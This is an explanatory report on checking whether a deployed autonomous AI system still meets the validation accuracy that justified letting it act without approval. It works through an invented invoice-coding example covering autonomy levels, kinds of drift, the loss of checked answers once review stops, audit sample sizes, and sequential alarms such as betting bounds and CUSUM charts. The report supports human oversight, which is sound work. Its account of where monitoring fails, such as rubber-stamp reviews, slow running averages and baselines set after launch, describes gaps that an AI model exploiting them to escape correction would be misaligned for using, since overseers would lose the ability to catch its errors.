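# Monitoring an autonomous AI system against the accuracy that justified its autonomy

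## What accuracy justifies autonomy, and how it can stop holding

Monitoring an autonomous AI system means checking after deployment whether it is still as accurate as it was when an organisation decided to let it act without a person approving each case. That decision often rests on a validation study, in which staff collect cases, establish the correct answer to each, run the system on them and count how often it is right. The resulting validation accuracy describes one version of the system on one set of cases at one time. The production accuracy, the share of real cases the system gets right after deployment, may be lower from the first day or fall later.

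*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on three workshops and 87 papers to describe how poorly equipped organisations are to notice when a system's accuracy stops holding. Most tests before release take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce the variety of real use. Workshop participants asked whether anyone had established a performance baseline, and named the lack of reliable correct answers as a barrier to measuring performance later. These are practitioners' opinions, but each gap they name makes it impossible to compare performance in validation and production.

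This report uses an invented example from here on. A company receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month, and an AI system assigns each one an accounting code. Before launch, the finance department tested the system on 2,000 invoices whose correct codes it had established, and the system got 1,940 right, or 97%. The company has set an accuracy floor of 95%, the lowest accuracy at which it accepts autonomous operation. Every month its accountants draw a random audit sample of 200 invoices and code them independently of the system's output. The system miscodes about 300 invoices a month at 97% accuracy and 500 at 95%. The expected number of errors in the audit sample is six at 97% and ten at 95%.

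### Placements, and the grounds for choosing one

A placement is the degree of independence that an organisation gives a system for a task. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) orders placements by the role left to the human user. The right-hand column below applies the paper's five roles to the invoice company.

| Human role | What the human does | The invoice system at this placement |
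|---|---|---|
| Operator | Directs the work and approves any action the system suggests | An accountant codes each invoice and accepts or rejects the suggested code |
| Collaborator | Shares the work and can take over any part of it | The system and the accountant divide the invoices and can change each other's entries |
| Consultant | Gives feedback and direction, without editing the output directly | The system codes all invoices and asks how to treat unfamiliar purchases |
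| Approver | Resolves blockers and signs off consequential actions | The system posts codes itself; an accountant signs off invoices above a set amount |
| Observer | Reads the logs and can shut the system down | The system posts every code |

On this scale, an approver sees only the exceptions, and a person who approves every case is called an operator. An organisation that stops approving every case therefore moves its system from the operator placement towards approver or observer.

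*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, lists two other scales, which rank agents by how much of a task they perform and by their role towards the user. The human role is more useful for monitoring because it determines how many of the system's answers a person still looks at.

High accuracy does not settle which placement a system should have. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each action, or let a weaker one run alone on a simple, well-defined task. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar separation in ExxonMobil's procedures. In those procedures, a capability assessment sets only the highest placement a system may receive. Reviewers then consider the impact of the system's actions, whether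 anyone can reverse them, and who answers for them.

The company applied this to two deployed systems and held each one level below its capability. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It could do the whole repair alone, but a person supervises it because an ungoverned repair job can corrupt the data pipelines downstream. The other helps engineers who must review about 20,000 field reports a year. It only advises, because nobody can verify its conclusions against an independent record and a sizing mistake cannot be undone once the equipment is down the well. Zheng and colleagues offer both systems as illustrations of the procedure, not as tests of whether the lower placement prevented any harm.

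The invoice company faces the same considerations on a smaller scale. An accountant can move a miscoded box of stationery to the right budget at any time before the books close. If the code also triggers a payment or a tax filing, the same error costs more and takes longer to undo, and 97% may be too low for a system that acts alone. (The costs can be turned into a floor by calculation, which comes up with the decision to reduce autonomy.)

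Human help also affects what an accuracy figure measures. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses a chosen accuracy threshold, a user steps in with approvals, then with advice, and so on until the agent passes. The amount of help it needed determines its autonomy level. By ExxonMobil's reasoning, that level would be an upper limit, because the test ignores the consequences of errors. Any validation study must also account for human help. If accountants had quietly corrected the system's misreadings during the study, the 97% would measure the accuracy of the system with their help and would be weak evidence of its accuracy alone.

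### Four kinds of drift

Drift is change over time in the inputs, in the relation between inputs and correct answers, or in the system's behaviour. The standard mathematical description of the first two uses X for the input, here the invoice, and y for the correct answer, here the code. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the field, splits their joint probability into P(X, y) = P(X) × P(y|X). A change in which inputs arrive alters P(X), a change in which answer is correct for a given input alters P(y|X), and both can happen together. The review uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint probability, while *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the term only for a change in P(y|X).

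*Input drift*, or covariate shift, is a change in P(X) while the relation stays fixed. Dolin and colleagues give a medical example, a shift in patient demographics. At the invoice company, a large supplier redesigns its invoices and moves the item description to a second page. The correct codes stay the same, but the system now misses the description. Accuracy can therefore change even when the relation does not. *Shift Happens* (2021), a paper on adjusting classifiers, states more generally that covariate shift can hurt any classifier that is not already the best possible one for every input.

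In *a changed relation*, the inputs stay the same but the right answer changes, as when new medical guidelines change a diagnosis. Suppose the finance department decides in January that cloud software subscriptions count as operating costs instead of equipment. January's software invoices look just like December's, so the system keeps giving them the old code. If subscriptions make up 4% of all invoices, accuracy drops from 97% to about 93% as soon as the rule changes.

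*A changed case mix*, which the literature calls label shift or prior probability shift, is a change in how often each correct answer occurs, while the cases belonging to each answer look the same as before. Dolin and colleagues use seasonal flu as their clinical example. For the invoices, suppose the system codes 88% of capital-equipment purchases correctly and 98% of everything else. With equipment at 10% of invoices, overall accuracy is 0.10 × 88% + 0.90 × 98% = 97%. If the company then starts building a warehouse and equipment rises to 30% of invoices, overall accuracy falls to the floor, 0.30 × 88% + 0.70 × 98% = 95%, even though the system is as accurate as before on each type of purchase.

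*A changed system* gives different answers to the same invoices. The system changes when the vendor replaces the underlying model or an employee edits its instructions. *Soei* (2026) proposes granting coding agents autonomy separately for each class of task and withdrawing it automatically when a metric crosses its threshold in tests or production. The paper's example is a model upgrade.

These kinds overlap in practice. The warehouse project also brings in new suppliers with unfamiliar layouts, so input drift and a changed case mix occur together. Someone with a motive to deceive the system may also cause a change deliberately. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) notes that an adversary, for instance in fraud detection, can introduce any of these shifts and keep varying them.

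Much drift does no damage. A supplier may redesign its invoices without causing the system to miscode any. Drift is harmful when it lowers accuracy by more than the tolerance, which is the fall from validation accuracy that the organisation accepts before it raises an alarm. Dolin and colleagues likewise separate a test for change in the data from a test for a fall in performance. They also warn that an average can hide a decline in a subgroup. In the warehouse example, the system's accuracy on equipment invoices was below 95% from the beginning, so a company that cares about those invoices needs an accuracy floor for them as well.

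### A gap on the first day, or a decline after launch

Accuracy in production can be lower than in validation even without drift. The paper on credit scoring names two main causes of mismatch between the data used to build a system and the data it receives in use. One is sample selection bias, in which the way people collected the cases left some kinds out. If the validation set has this bias, the gap in accuracy is present at launch. The other is an environment that changes over time or from place to place, which causes accuracy to decline after launch.

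A first-day gap can also have causes other than unrepresentative cases. The finance department might have validated the system on invoices from head office, where the scans are clean, and then deployed it to every branch. It might have validated the system on a different task, giving it typed text when in production it has to read the scan first. Or the study and the auditors might have measured accuracy differently, with the study accepting any code in the right account group and the auditors requiring the full code. Accuracy would then appear to fall even if both teams checked the same answers for the same invoices.

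The remedy depends on whether the gap existed at launch or opened later. If it existed at launch, the 97% never described the company's invoices, so restoring an earlier version of the system won't help. The company has to repeat the validation on representative cases with the production measure, or reweight the old results to the true mix if the study included enough of each kind, and then decide again whether the system clears the floor. It may find that it should not have granted autonomy. If accuracy really declined after launch, the original decision was sound, and the company has to find what changed and then reverse a faulty update, teach the system the new coding rule, or send the affected invoices back to accountants.

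Early audits are needed to distinguish these situations, because comparing only the latest audit with the validation study gives the same result for both. If accuracy is 94% in month twelve, it may have been 94% all along or 97% until October. The best time to start auditing is before autonomy begins. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a framework for developing agents under human direction, includes a sandbox stage in which a supervisor reviews every output before it takes effect. A month of this at the invoice company would yield up to 10,000 reviewed answers on current invoices from every branch, and would expose most first-day gaps while a person could still catch the errors.

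### Autonomy removes the evidence that justified it

A checked answer, which machine-learning papers call a label, is the correct answer to a case as established by an outcome or a reviewer. An accountant who approves or corrects every code produces checked answers in the course of ordinary work. Once the company stops requiring approval, it loses the checked answers it needs to test whether the system still deserves its placement. Outcomes rarely make up for the lost reviews. Dolin and colleagues observe that correct answers after deployment are often late, expensive or unavailable. For example, a miscoded invoice may surface only at the annual audit, or never.

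In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) analyses a close parallel in product development. A team releases some changes and abandons others based on offline tests alone, and runs live experiments only on the changes it is unsure about. From then on, it sees real outcomes only for those uncertain changes. The confident decisions "stop producing outcome labels", so if good test scores stop predicting good outcomes for those decisions, the data from the remaining experiments can look the same as before. The analysis concerns product changes rather than individual cases, but the remedy of checking a random fraction of the confident decisions anyway carries over directly.

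Random sampling matters because reviewing only the cases that the system marks as uncertain, as many organisations would prefer, creates a version of the selective labels problem. Accountants who see only flagged invoices learn nothing about the codes that the system assigned confidently but got wrong. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) illustrates the problem with a child-maltreatment hotline, where researchers observe an outcome only for the calls that a screener takes up. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls for sampled review of unflagged cases. If reviewers deliberately oversample some kinds of case, they must reweight the results to match the real case mix before quoting a production accuracy.

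Several published schemes for granting autonomy rely on a signal that disappears in this way. *The Digital Apprentice* relies mainly on the correction rate, the share of outputs in the window that required a human correction. A high rate triggers demotion to a placement with more human approval. If nobody reviews the outputs, nobody records a correction, and the rate falls to zero regardless of accuracy. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a design for network operations, counts how often humans override the agent, yet its autonomous level has no human involvement for approved categories of incident. That design also uses the failure rate in each category to trigger demotion, which can work for a network fault that visibly persists but would not work for invoice codes, because a wrong code looks as plausible as a right one.

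*HAIF* (2026), a framework for mixed teams of people and AI, keeps some review at every tier, moving from full review to sampling and then to periodic audit. It suggests that teams without past data start by sampling 20% of outputs. For the invoice company, that would mean 2,000 a month, ten times the 200 it actually audits. Statistical analysis is needed to determine what an audit of 200 cases can detect.

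Universal approval doesn't reliably produce checked answers, because a tired accountant who clicks "accept" 400 times a day may approve answers without checking them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that a system under this kind of approval is in practice more autonomous than the policy states. To show that reviewers are really checking, it recommends that organisations record how long reviews take, how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and whether they notice material mistakes in harmless test proposals. For the same reason, the company's auditors code their 200 invoices without first seeing the system's answers.

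### The record to make when granting autonomy

A later comparison is only as reliable as the organisation's description of what it measured at the start. Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates", each valid for stated technical specifications and a stated environment, and renewed when either changes. An internal record can serve the same purpose. For the invoice system, the record might read as follows.

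| Item | Entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Assign one accounting code to a scanned supplier invoice and post it without approval | Extra duties added later look like a loss of accuracy |
| Population | Invoices from all branches over the past twelve months, drawn at random | Nobody can tell an unrepresentative study from drift |
| Metric | Share of invoices with the full code correct | Two different measures produce a false gap |
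| Reviewer standard | Current coding manual; two accountants code separately and a third settles disagreements | A stricter reviewer looks like a worse system |
| System version | Model, instructions and connected tools, with dates | Nobody can link a decline to an update |
| Sample size | 2,000 cases, 1,940 correct | Nobody can calculate the uncertainty in the 97% |
| Floor | 95% | The minimum becomes negotiable after a bad month |
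| Tolerance | Two percentage points | Nobody knows how large a fall calls for action |

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of the literature on running machine-learning systems, notes that different reviewers may interpret correctness differently. Organisations may be tempted to skip the reviewer standard because the correct answer seems obvious until two people disagree. If reviewers disagree on 3% of invoices, the disagreement equals the system's measured error rate.

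The floor and the tolerance set the same threshold in this example, because two points below 97% is 95%. If the system had scored 99% in validation, they would differ: a fall to 96.5% would exceed the tolerance and call for an investigation while the system was still above the floor.

The company should also keep the 2,000 validation invoices with their correct codes. When the audits show a drop in accuracy, it can run the current system on those invoices. A score of 93% would point to a change in the system. If the score is still 97%, the accountants should look at what has changed in the invoices or in the coding manual.

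## The statistics of comparing production accuracy with validation accuracy

The 97% in the invoice company's record is an estimate. If the finance department had drawn a different 2,000 invoices from the same year, it would probably have counted a few more or fewer than 60 errors. Dolin and colleagues treat the number of correct answers as a binomial count, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses, and the uncertainty can be calculated from that distribution. For 1,940 correct codes out of 2,000, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 96.2% to 97.7%. (Intervals calculated this way contain the true accuracy in about 95 studies out of 100.) The lower end is above the 95% floor, so the study supports the decision to let the system act alone. A study of 200 invoices with 194 correct would also give 97%, but its interval would run from 93.6% to 98.6%, and the company could not have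 ruled out an accuracy below the floor.

The calculation assumes that the cases are drawn independently, which is true if auditors pick invoices one at a time and at random. If they instead pulled every invoice from a few suppliers, one misread layout would cause repeated errors, and the interval would be too narrow. The calculation also assumes that the accountants' codes are correct, although reviewers sometimes disagree.

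### What to compare production with

Suppose after six months the accountants have audited 1,200 invoices and found 1,150 coded correctly. That is an accuracy of 95.8%, with a 95% interval of 94.5% to 96.8%. Whether the system's accuracy has declined depends on which figure the company compares this with.

| Reference | Value | Verdict on the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Validation score, taken as exact | 97% | The whole interval lies below it, so accuracy has fallen |
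| Lower end of the validation interval | 96.2% | The interval contains it, so the audit does not establish a fall |
| Accuracy floor | 95% | The interval contains it, so the system may be on either side |

Taking 97% as exact overstates the evidence, because the validation study had its own sampling error. Using the lower end of its interval makes a rough allowance for that. A two-sample z test does it properly. It divides the difference between the two scores by a standard error that combines both studies:

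z = (0.970 − 0.958) ÷ √(0.970 × 0.030 ÷ 2,000 + 0.958 × 0.042 ÷ 1,200) ≈ 1.7

A two-sided test at the 5% level requires a z-statistic of at least 1.96. The fall in accuracy could therefore be due to chance once the company counts the uncertainty in both the validation and production figures, even though it looked significant when the 97% was treated as exact.

Dolin and colleagues propose running two tests side by side for medical AI. "Performance deviation testing" checks whether accuracy has dropped from its baseline by more than a tolerance, and "specification threshold testing" checks whether it is below a fixed minimum. The invoice company's record already includes both limits, a two-point tolerance and a 95% minimum. Neither test raises an alarm in this example, because observed accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, to 95.8%.

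Both tests presume that the system is acceptable unless the audit provides enough evidence against it. This favours the system when the audit is small, because 20 invoices will hardly ever provide enough evidence. A stricter company could instead require the audit to show that accuracy is above the floor. The same 1,200 invoices would not meet that requirement either, because the one-sided 95% lower bound is 94.8%. After six months of auditing, the company still can't show whether the system is above or below the floor.

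### Why the system that scored best tends to score lower later

Accuracy can disappoint in production even if the validation cases were representative and nothing changed afterwards. Suppose the finance department had written ten versions of the system's instructions and tested each on 2,000 invoices, and suppose all ten had a true accuracy of 96.5%. Chance alone would spread their scores, with a standard deviation of 0.41 points. The best of ten independent scores lies on average about one and a half standard deviations above the mean, so the winning version would score about 97.1% and then return to 96.5% in production. On 200 invoices each, the winner would score more than 98% and fall further. (If all ten versions ran on the same invoices they would share some of their luck, and the effect would be smaller.)

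Validation scores can be too high even when a company tests only one version. If the company grants autonomy only when the score reaches a pass mark, a system is more likely to pass when its study happens to overestimate its accuracy, so passing scores are too high on average. The overestimate is worse if staff keep adjusting the instructions until the errors on the validation invoices disappear.

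The remedy is to choose the version on one set of invoices and measure its accuracy once on another. The second score played no part in the choice, so selection has not inflated it. Without that second measurement, the company should expect accuracy to drop by half a point in the first audits, and it will look for drift that did not occur.

### How many audited cases it takes

The sample a company needs depends on the fall it wants to detect and on the two kinds of mistake it will accept. Suppose it wants to distinguish 95% from a known 97%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if accuracy is still 97% and an 80% chance of an alarm if accuracy is 95%. The usual formula for a proportion gives

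n = [(1.645 × √(0.97 × 0.03) + 0.842 × √(0.95 × 0.05)) ÷ (0.97 − 0.95)]² ≈ 540

The multipliers 1.645 and 0.842 are the standard normal values for a one-sided 5% error rate and 80% power. The formula divides by the square of the fall in accuracy, so detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times the sample. The table uses the same error rate and power for other comparisons.

| Comparison | Audited cases needed | Time at 200 a month |
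|---|---|---|
| 92% against a known 97% | About 100 | Two weeks |
| 95% against a known 97% | About 540 | Nearly three months |
| 95% against a 97% estimated from 2,000 cases | About 800 | Four months |
| 94% against a floor of 95% | About 3,100 | More than fifteen months |

By auditing 200 invoices a month, the company can therefore detect a collapse in accuracy quickly, but it needs about three months to detect a fall to the floor and more than a year to show that a system is one point below it. With the 20% sampling that HAIF suggests as a starting point, the company would audit 2,000 invoices a month and have the 540 cases it needs to detect a fall to the floor in just over a week.

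A single month's audit is even weaker evidence. At 97% accuracy, the accountants find eleven or more errors in their 200 invoices in about 4% of months. If the company raises an alarm at eleven errors, a system that has slipped to 95% accuracy will trigger it in only 42% of months, and one that has slipped to 92% will trigger it in 93% of months.

The normal approximation behind these formulas needs at least five expected errors and five expected correct answers, according to Dolin and colleagues. A sample of 200 invoices at 97% accuracy just meets that condition, with six expected errors. A single branch with 50 audited invoices has only 1.5 expected errors, so the company should use exact binomial probabilities there.

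### Why a monthly test multiplies false alarms

An ordinary test's 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single run. If the company runs the test on a new sample every month and the system's accuracy stays at 97%, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The eleven-error rule has a monthly false-alarm rate of 4%, so its chance over the year is 39%.

Pooling all the audits so far and retesting the total each month has the same problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated the effect with a stream of results whose true average was 60%. They computed an ordinary lower bound with a 10% error rate and updated it as up to 1,000 results came in. At any one sample size chosen in advance, the bound was wrong in about 10% of runs. But the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least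 once soon exceeded 10%, because each update gave random variation another chance to push the bound above the true average.

The familiar correction divides the permitted probability of a false alarm among the tests. If that probability is 5% across twelve monthly tests, each test is allowed about 0.4%, and the invoice company would need to see fourteen errors in a month before concluding that accuracy had fallen. A system with 95% accuracy makes that many errors in only 13% of months. The correction also requires the company to decide in advance how long to test. Podkopaev and Ramdas spread the permitted probability over an unlimited series of tests, and the resulting bounds were valid but looser than bounds designed for continuous use.

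### An alarm that allows continuous monitoring

A bound designed for continuous use is easiest to understand as a bet. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, start a gambler with one unit of money, who stakes part of it, before each checked case, against the claim that the error rate is at most some limit ε. After the case, the money is multiplied by

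1 + λ × (z − ε)

where z is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and λ is the stake, which may depend only on earlier cases. Take a limit of 5% and a stake of 0.63. Each wrong code then multiplies the money by 1.6, and each right code by 0.968. If the error rate really is 5% or less, no staking plan makes money on average, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most one in 20. An alarm at 20 units thus has a false-alarm probability of 5% over the whole life of the system, however often anyone looks. If the error rate is 8% from the start, the bet reaches 20 units after about 370 audited invoices.

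Running the bet against every possible limit at once gives a bound on the error rate, which is the lowest limit the bets have not yet ruled out. Podkopaev and Ramdas use such bounds to compare production with validation. They work with risk, meaning expected loss, which for accuracy is the error rate. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a tolerance and a total false-alarm probability, and split that probability between validation and production, usually in half.
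2. Calculate an upper bound on the validation error from the validation sample. This happens once.
3. After each checked production case, or each batch, recalculate a lower bound on the production error that is valid at all times.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound on the production error exceeds the upper bound on the validation error plus the tolerance.

If production error is within the tolerance, an alarm can occur only when one of the two bounds is wrong, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the bounds' error probabilities. This guarantee requires no assumptions about the form of the drift.

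For the invoice company, with a total false-alarm probability of 5%, the upper bound on the validation error is about 3.8%. Adding the two-point tolerance puts the alarm line at 5.8%. Even a test tuned in advance to an 8% error rate would need about 930 audited invoices, nearly five months' worth, to show that the error rate is above that line. A system whose error rate settles at 5.5% has fallen below the accuracy floor but will probably never trigger the alarm. Using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that doesn't account for how little the results vary when errors are rare, would raise the upper bound to 6.0% and the alarm line to 8.0%. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that bounds that adapt to the variation detected harmful shifts sooner in their simulations.

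They also allow a fixed limit instead of a comparison with validation accuracy. If the company tests against its floor, the uncertainty in the validation study no longer affects the result, and the line moves down to 5%. The 370 invoices calculated above are then enough to detect an 8% error rate. The floor is therefore the better reference for deciding whether the system may keep acting alone, and it requires checking fewer invoices.

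Because the procedure measures errors, it can avoid raising an alarm over harmless drift. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and then fed it distorted ones, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. The only distortion that consistently triggered the alarm was shifting and distorting the position of the digits, arguably the mildest change to a human eye. A monitor that measured how different the images looked would have had no basis for singling it out.

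### Adding machine-made answers to a few checked ones

The main cost of all these methods is the accountants' time. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce it by having another model supply answers for cases that nobody has checked. Those answers contain mistakes, so the method measures the mistakes on the checked cases and subtracts them. For each period, the estimated error rate is

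η × (apparent error on unchecked cases) + (true error on checked cases) − η × (apparent error on checked cases)

"Apparent error" is the share of cases in which the system disagrees with the second model, and η sets the weight given to the machine-made answers. When η = 0, the formula reduces to the ordinary audit.

Suppose a second model codes 2,000 unaudited invoices and disagrees with the deployed system on 7% of them. On the 200 audited invoices it disagrees on 6%, while the accountants find that the deployed system's true error rate is 4%. The second model overstates the error rate by two points, so with η = 1 the corrected estimate is 7% + 4% − 6% = 5%. If the second model were consistently worse, both disagreement rates would rise together and the correction would cancel the rise. The estimate is unbiased for any η fixed before the period's data arrive, even if the second model is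 inaccurate.

A good second model makes the estimate more precise. Suppose it disagrees with the system on seven of the eight invoices that the accountants found miscoded, and on five that were coded correctly. With η at about 0.5, the variance of the estimate falls by about 45%, as if the company had audited 360 invoices instead of 200. With η = 1, the variance falls by less than 10%, because the second model's mistakes count at full weight. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate the best η from recent periods, then use the corrected estimate in the same alarm rule as Podkopaev and Ramdas.

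They tested the method on streams with one checked and fifteen unchecked cases at each step, so the step number equals the number of checked answers so far. In an image-classification test, they gradually added noise, and the true average error passed the permitted limit at step 600. The new method raised its alarm at about step 760, and the method that used only checked answers raised its alarm at about step 800. A monitor that used no checked answers raised no alarm during the test.

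Another test monitored a small language model that answered questions from medical, scientific and common-sense benchmarks, while a larger language model acted as the judge and supplied the extra answers. From step 200 the researchers introduced questions that the small model could not answer correctly. The average error passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 530 without the judge and about step 500 with it, and better judges led to earlier alarms.

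| Judge model | Average alarm, η fixed at 1 | Average alarm, η adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

The weakest judge with a fixed η saved almost nothing. In a further image test, using an inaccurate second model with a fixed η could even delay the alarm compared with using checked answers alone, while the version with an adjusted η performed about as well as checked answers alone. The loss occurs because the corrected estimate can fall below 0 or rise above 1, which widens the bounds, and a poor predictor does not reduce the variance enough to compensate.

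The savings are useful but modest. With the best judge, the wait fell from about 250 checked answers to 170, measured from when the error passed the limit. Zhang and colleagues also allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25% in these experiments, far more than the 5% in the invoice example, and a stricter setting would lengthen every delay. The changes were artificial, and although the change in the language-model test was severe, the alarm still came about 250 to 300 checked answers after the difficult questions began.

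### How good months hide a new decline

Part of that delay comes from the quantity the method tracks. Zhang and colleagues monitor the running risk, which is the average error over all periods since deployment. Podkopaev and Ramdas do the same in the version of their test that allows for continuing drift. Because the average still includes any good early months, it rises slowly when recent errors increase.

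Suppose the invoice system runs at 3% error for twelve months and then jumps to 8%. After m further months the running average is (12 × 3% + m × 8%) ÷ (12 + m), which reaches the 5% limit when m is eight. During those eight months the system miscodes about 6,400 invoices, 4,000 more than it would have at its old error rate. If the jump came after two years at 3%, the average would take sixteen months to reach the limit. These figures are for the true average, which can't be observed directly, and a cautious lower bound on it crosses the limit even later.

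Zhang and colleagues defend the running average as a measure of persistent degradation, in contrast to methods that react to momentary violations. Persistent degradation is the wrong target for deciding whether the system should keep acting alone, though it is a reasonable one if the company wants to know how much damage the system has done over its lifetime.

Timans and colleagues test the current error rate instead, but past results still delay detection. With the stake fixed at 0.63, the gambler in the earlier example would lose nearly everything during the twelve good months and then need more than two years at 8% error to reach 20 units. Their procedure avoids this by setting the stake to zero whenever recent results give no reason to bet. If the stake is based on the whole history, however, betting resumes only when the running average passes the limit. In their analysis, the worst-case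 delay grows with the time before the change.

A *moving window* discards old results. The table shows when the average error rate in each window would first exceed 5% after the jump to 8%, and how much that average fluctuates by chance when the underlying rate is 3%.

| Results in the average | Month in which it exceeds 5% | Standard error at 3% error |
|---|---|---|
| Latest month, 200 invoices | First | 1.2 points |
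| Latest three months, 600 invoices | Second | 0.7 points |
| Latest six months, 1,200 invoices | Third | 0.5 points |
| Everything since launch | Ninth | 0.35 points at month twelve |

Short windows react faster but raise more false alarms. Timans and colleagues report the same trade-off in their experiments, which used windows of 50 observations for one task and 365 for another, and they call the choice delicate. A three-month window suits the invoice company reasonably well, though it gives a bad month no more weight than the two before it and later drops that month all at once.

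The *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954, has no fixed window. It adds up the excess over a target and starts again from zero whenever the total would become negative. Dolin and colleagues give the upper half of the chart as

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (xₜ − μ₀) − k), with an alarm when Sₜ > h

Here xₜ is the latest result, μ₀ the target, k an allowance for ordinary variation and h the alarm limit. For the monthly audits, xₜ is the number of errors and μ₀ is six. A sensible k is two, half the distance between the six errors expected at 97% and the ten expected at 95%. If h is five and the accountants find 9, 8, 11 and 10 errors in successive months, the chart goes from zero to 1, 1, 4 and 6 and raises an alarm in the fourth month, even though no single month looked extraordinary.

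With these settings, the chart raises a false alarm about once in ten years if accuracy stays at 97%. A rule that raises an alarm after thirteen errors in one month has about the same false alarm rate, so the comparison is fair. If accuracy slips to 95%, the chart takes three and a half months on average to detect the drop, and the thirteen-error rule takes nearly five. If accuracy falls to 92%, both detect it within a month and a half. The chart is therefore better mainly at detecting small, lasting declines, which people are also least likely to notice themselves.

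Another form of the chart shows more clearly why resetting to zero works. For each case, it adds to a running total the logarithm of how much more probable the result is under the bad error rate than under the good one. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which applies the chart to the reasoning steps of language models, notes that the total equals the strongest evidence over all possible starting points. In effect, the chart tests every past date as the possible start of the decline.

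Sequential tests can use the same idea. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) describes how a long history before the change dilutes the evidence in a test that began on the first day. It proposes running the test from every past date and combining the results. *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) starts a new test in each round, so one test begins at the change and uses only results from after it. An alarm is raised as soon as any test rejects the null hypothesis. Podkopaev and Ramdas also mention this extension of their own method.

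A single sequential test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but a company that keeps starting new tests will eventually get one. Restarted tests instead guarantee a minimum average time until the first false alarm. If each test has false-alarm probability δ, that average is at least 1/δ times the interval between test starts. With δ at 5% and a new test each month, the average is at least 20 months. If the company starts a new test with every audited invoice, the same δ guarantees an average of only 20 invoices, so it must choose a far smaller δ. For a system that may run for years, an occasional false alarm is worth accepting in order to notice a decline in its second year as fast as one in its first month.

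The company will detect a larger fall in accuracy sooner, whichever test it restarts. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that its own method has a shorter expected delay when the increase in loss is larger.

The target in a CUSUM chart should come from the validation study or the floor. If the company sets it from the first months of production, any gap that existed at launch becomes part of the baseline, and the chart will never detect it. Podkopaev and Ramdas showed the same weakness in tests that detect only changes within the production stream. They simulated a classifier whose accuracy was more than ten points below its validation level from the first case, and the tests raised no alarm because nothing in the stream was changing.

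### Adjusting for case mix, and checking subgroups

As in the warehouse example, overall accuracy can fall because the case mix changes while the system stays the same. For example, a system that diagnoses flu might recognise 90% of the patients who have it (its sensitivity) and correctly clear 98% of those who don't (its specificity). In October, when 10% of patients have flu, its accuracy is 0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 98% = 97.2%. In January, when 30% have it, its accuracy is 0.30 × 90% + 0.70 × 98% = 95.6%. A large enough audit would detect this 1.6-point fall.

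To find out whether the system itself has changed, the hospital can reweight the January results to October's mix. It measures sensitivity and specificity among the audited patients, then weights sensitivity by October's 10% share of patients with flu and specificity by the 90% share without. If the result is again 97.2%, the case mix explains the whole fall. Reweighting can also predict January's accuracy from the validation study. Each validation case gets a weight equal to January's share of patients with the same correct answer divided by October's share, which is 3 for patients with flu and about 0.78 for the others. The weighted accuracy, 95.6%, is the figure to expect in January.

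The unadjusted figure still matters because it describes the patients the system is treating now. If the hospital's floor were 96%, the system would be below it in January, and its decisions would be no safer just because the software had no fault. The adjustment does change how the hospital should fix the problem. Searching for a faulty update would waste time, whereas Dolin and colleagues point out that a shift of this kind may need only new decision thresholds or probabilities adjusted to the new share of flu cases.

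Accuracy predicted from the validation study is reliable only if the cases within each group resemble those in the study. If January's flu patients have a new variant with different symptoms, sensitivity may change along with prevalence, and weights based on prevalence alone won't account for the change in sensitivity. The hospital has to compare both sensitivity and specificity with their earlier values, which requires enough checked answers in each group.

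Results by group are necessary even when the mix of patients is stable. If sensitivity drops from 90% to 80% while 10% of patients have flu, overall accuracy falls only from 97.2% to 96.2%. That is within a two-point tolerance, yet the system misses twice as many flu patients. An audit of 200 patients would include about 20 with flu. If the system recognised 18 of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from about 70% to 97%, too wide to distinguish the old level from the new one. A hospital that wants to detect a rise in missed cases has to base the size of its audit on the number of flu patients the sample will contain.

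Accuracy can also rise for one group and fall for another while overall accuracy stays the same. Dolin and colleagues propose a test that can detect such shifts by comparing the joint distribution of case characteristics and correctness before and after deployment. They list finding the affected groups as an open problem, and suggest looking for the group with the largest decline among those above a minimum size. The methods assume that cases within each period are independent, and the proposal covers only predictive models, not language models or other generative systems.

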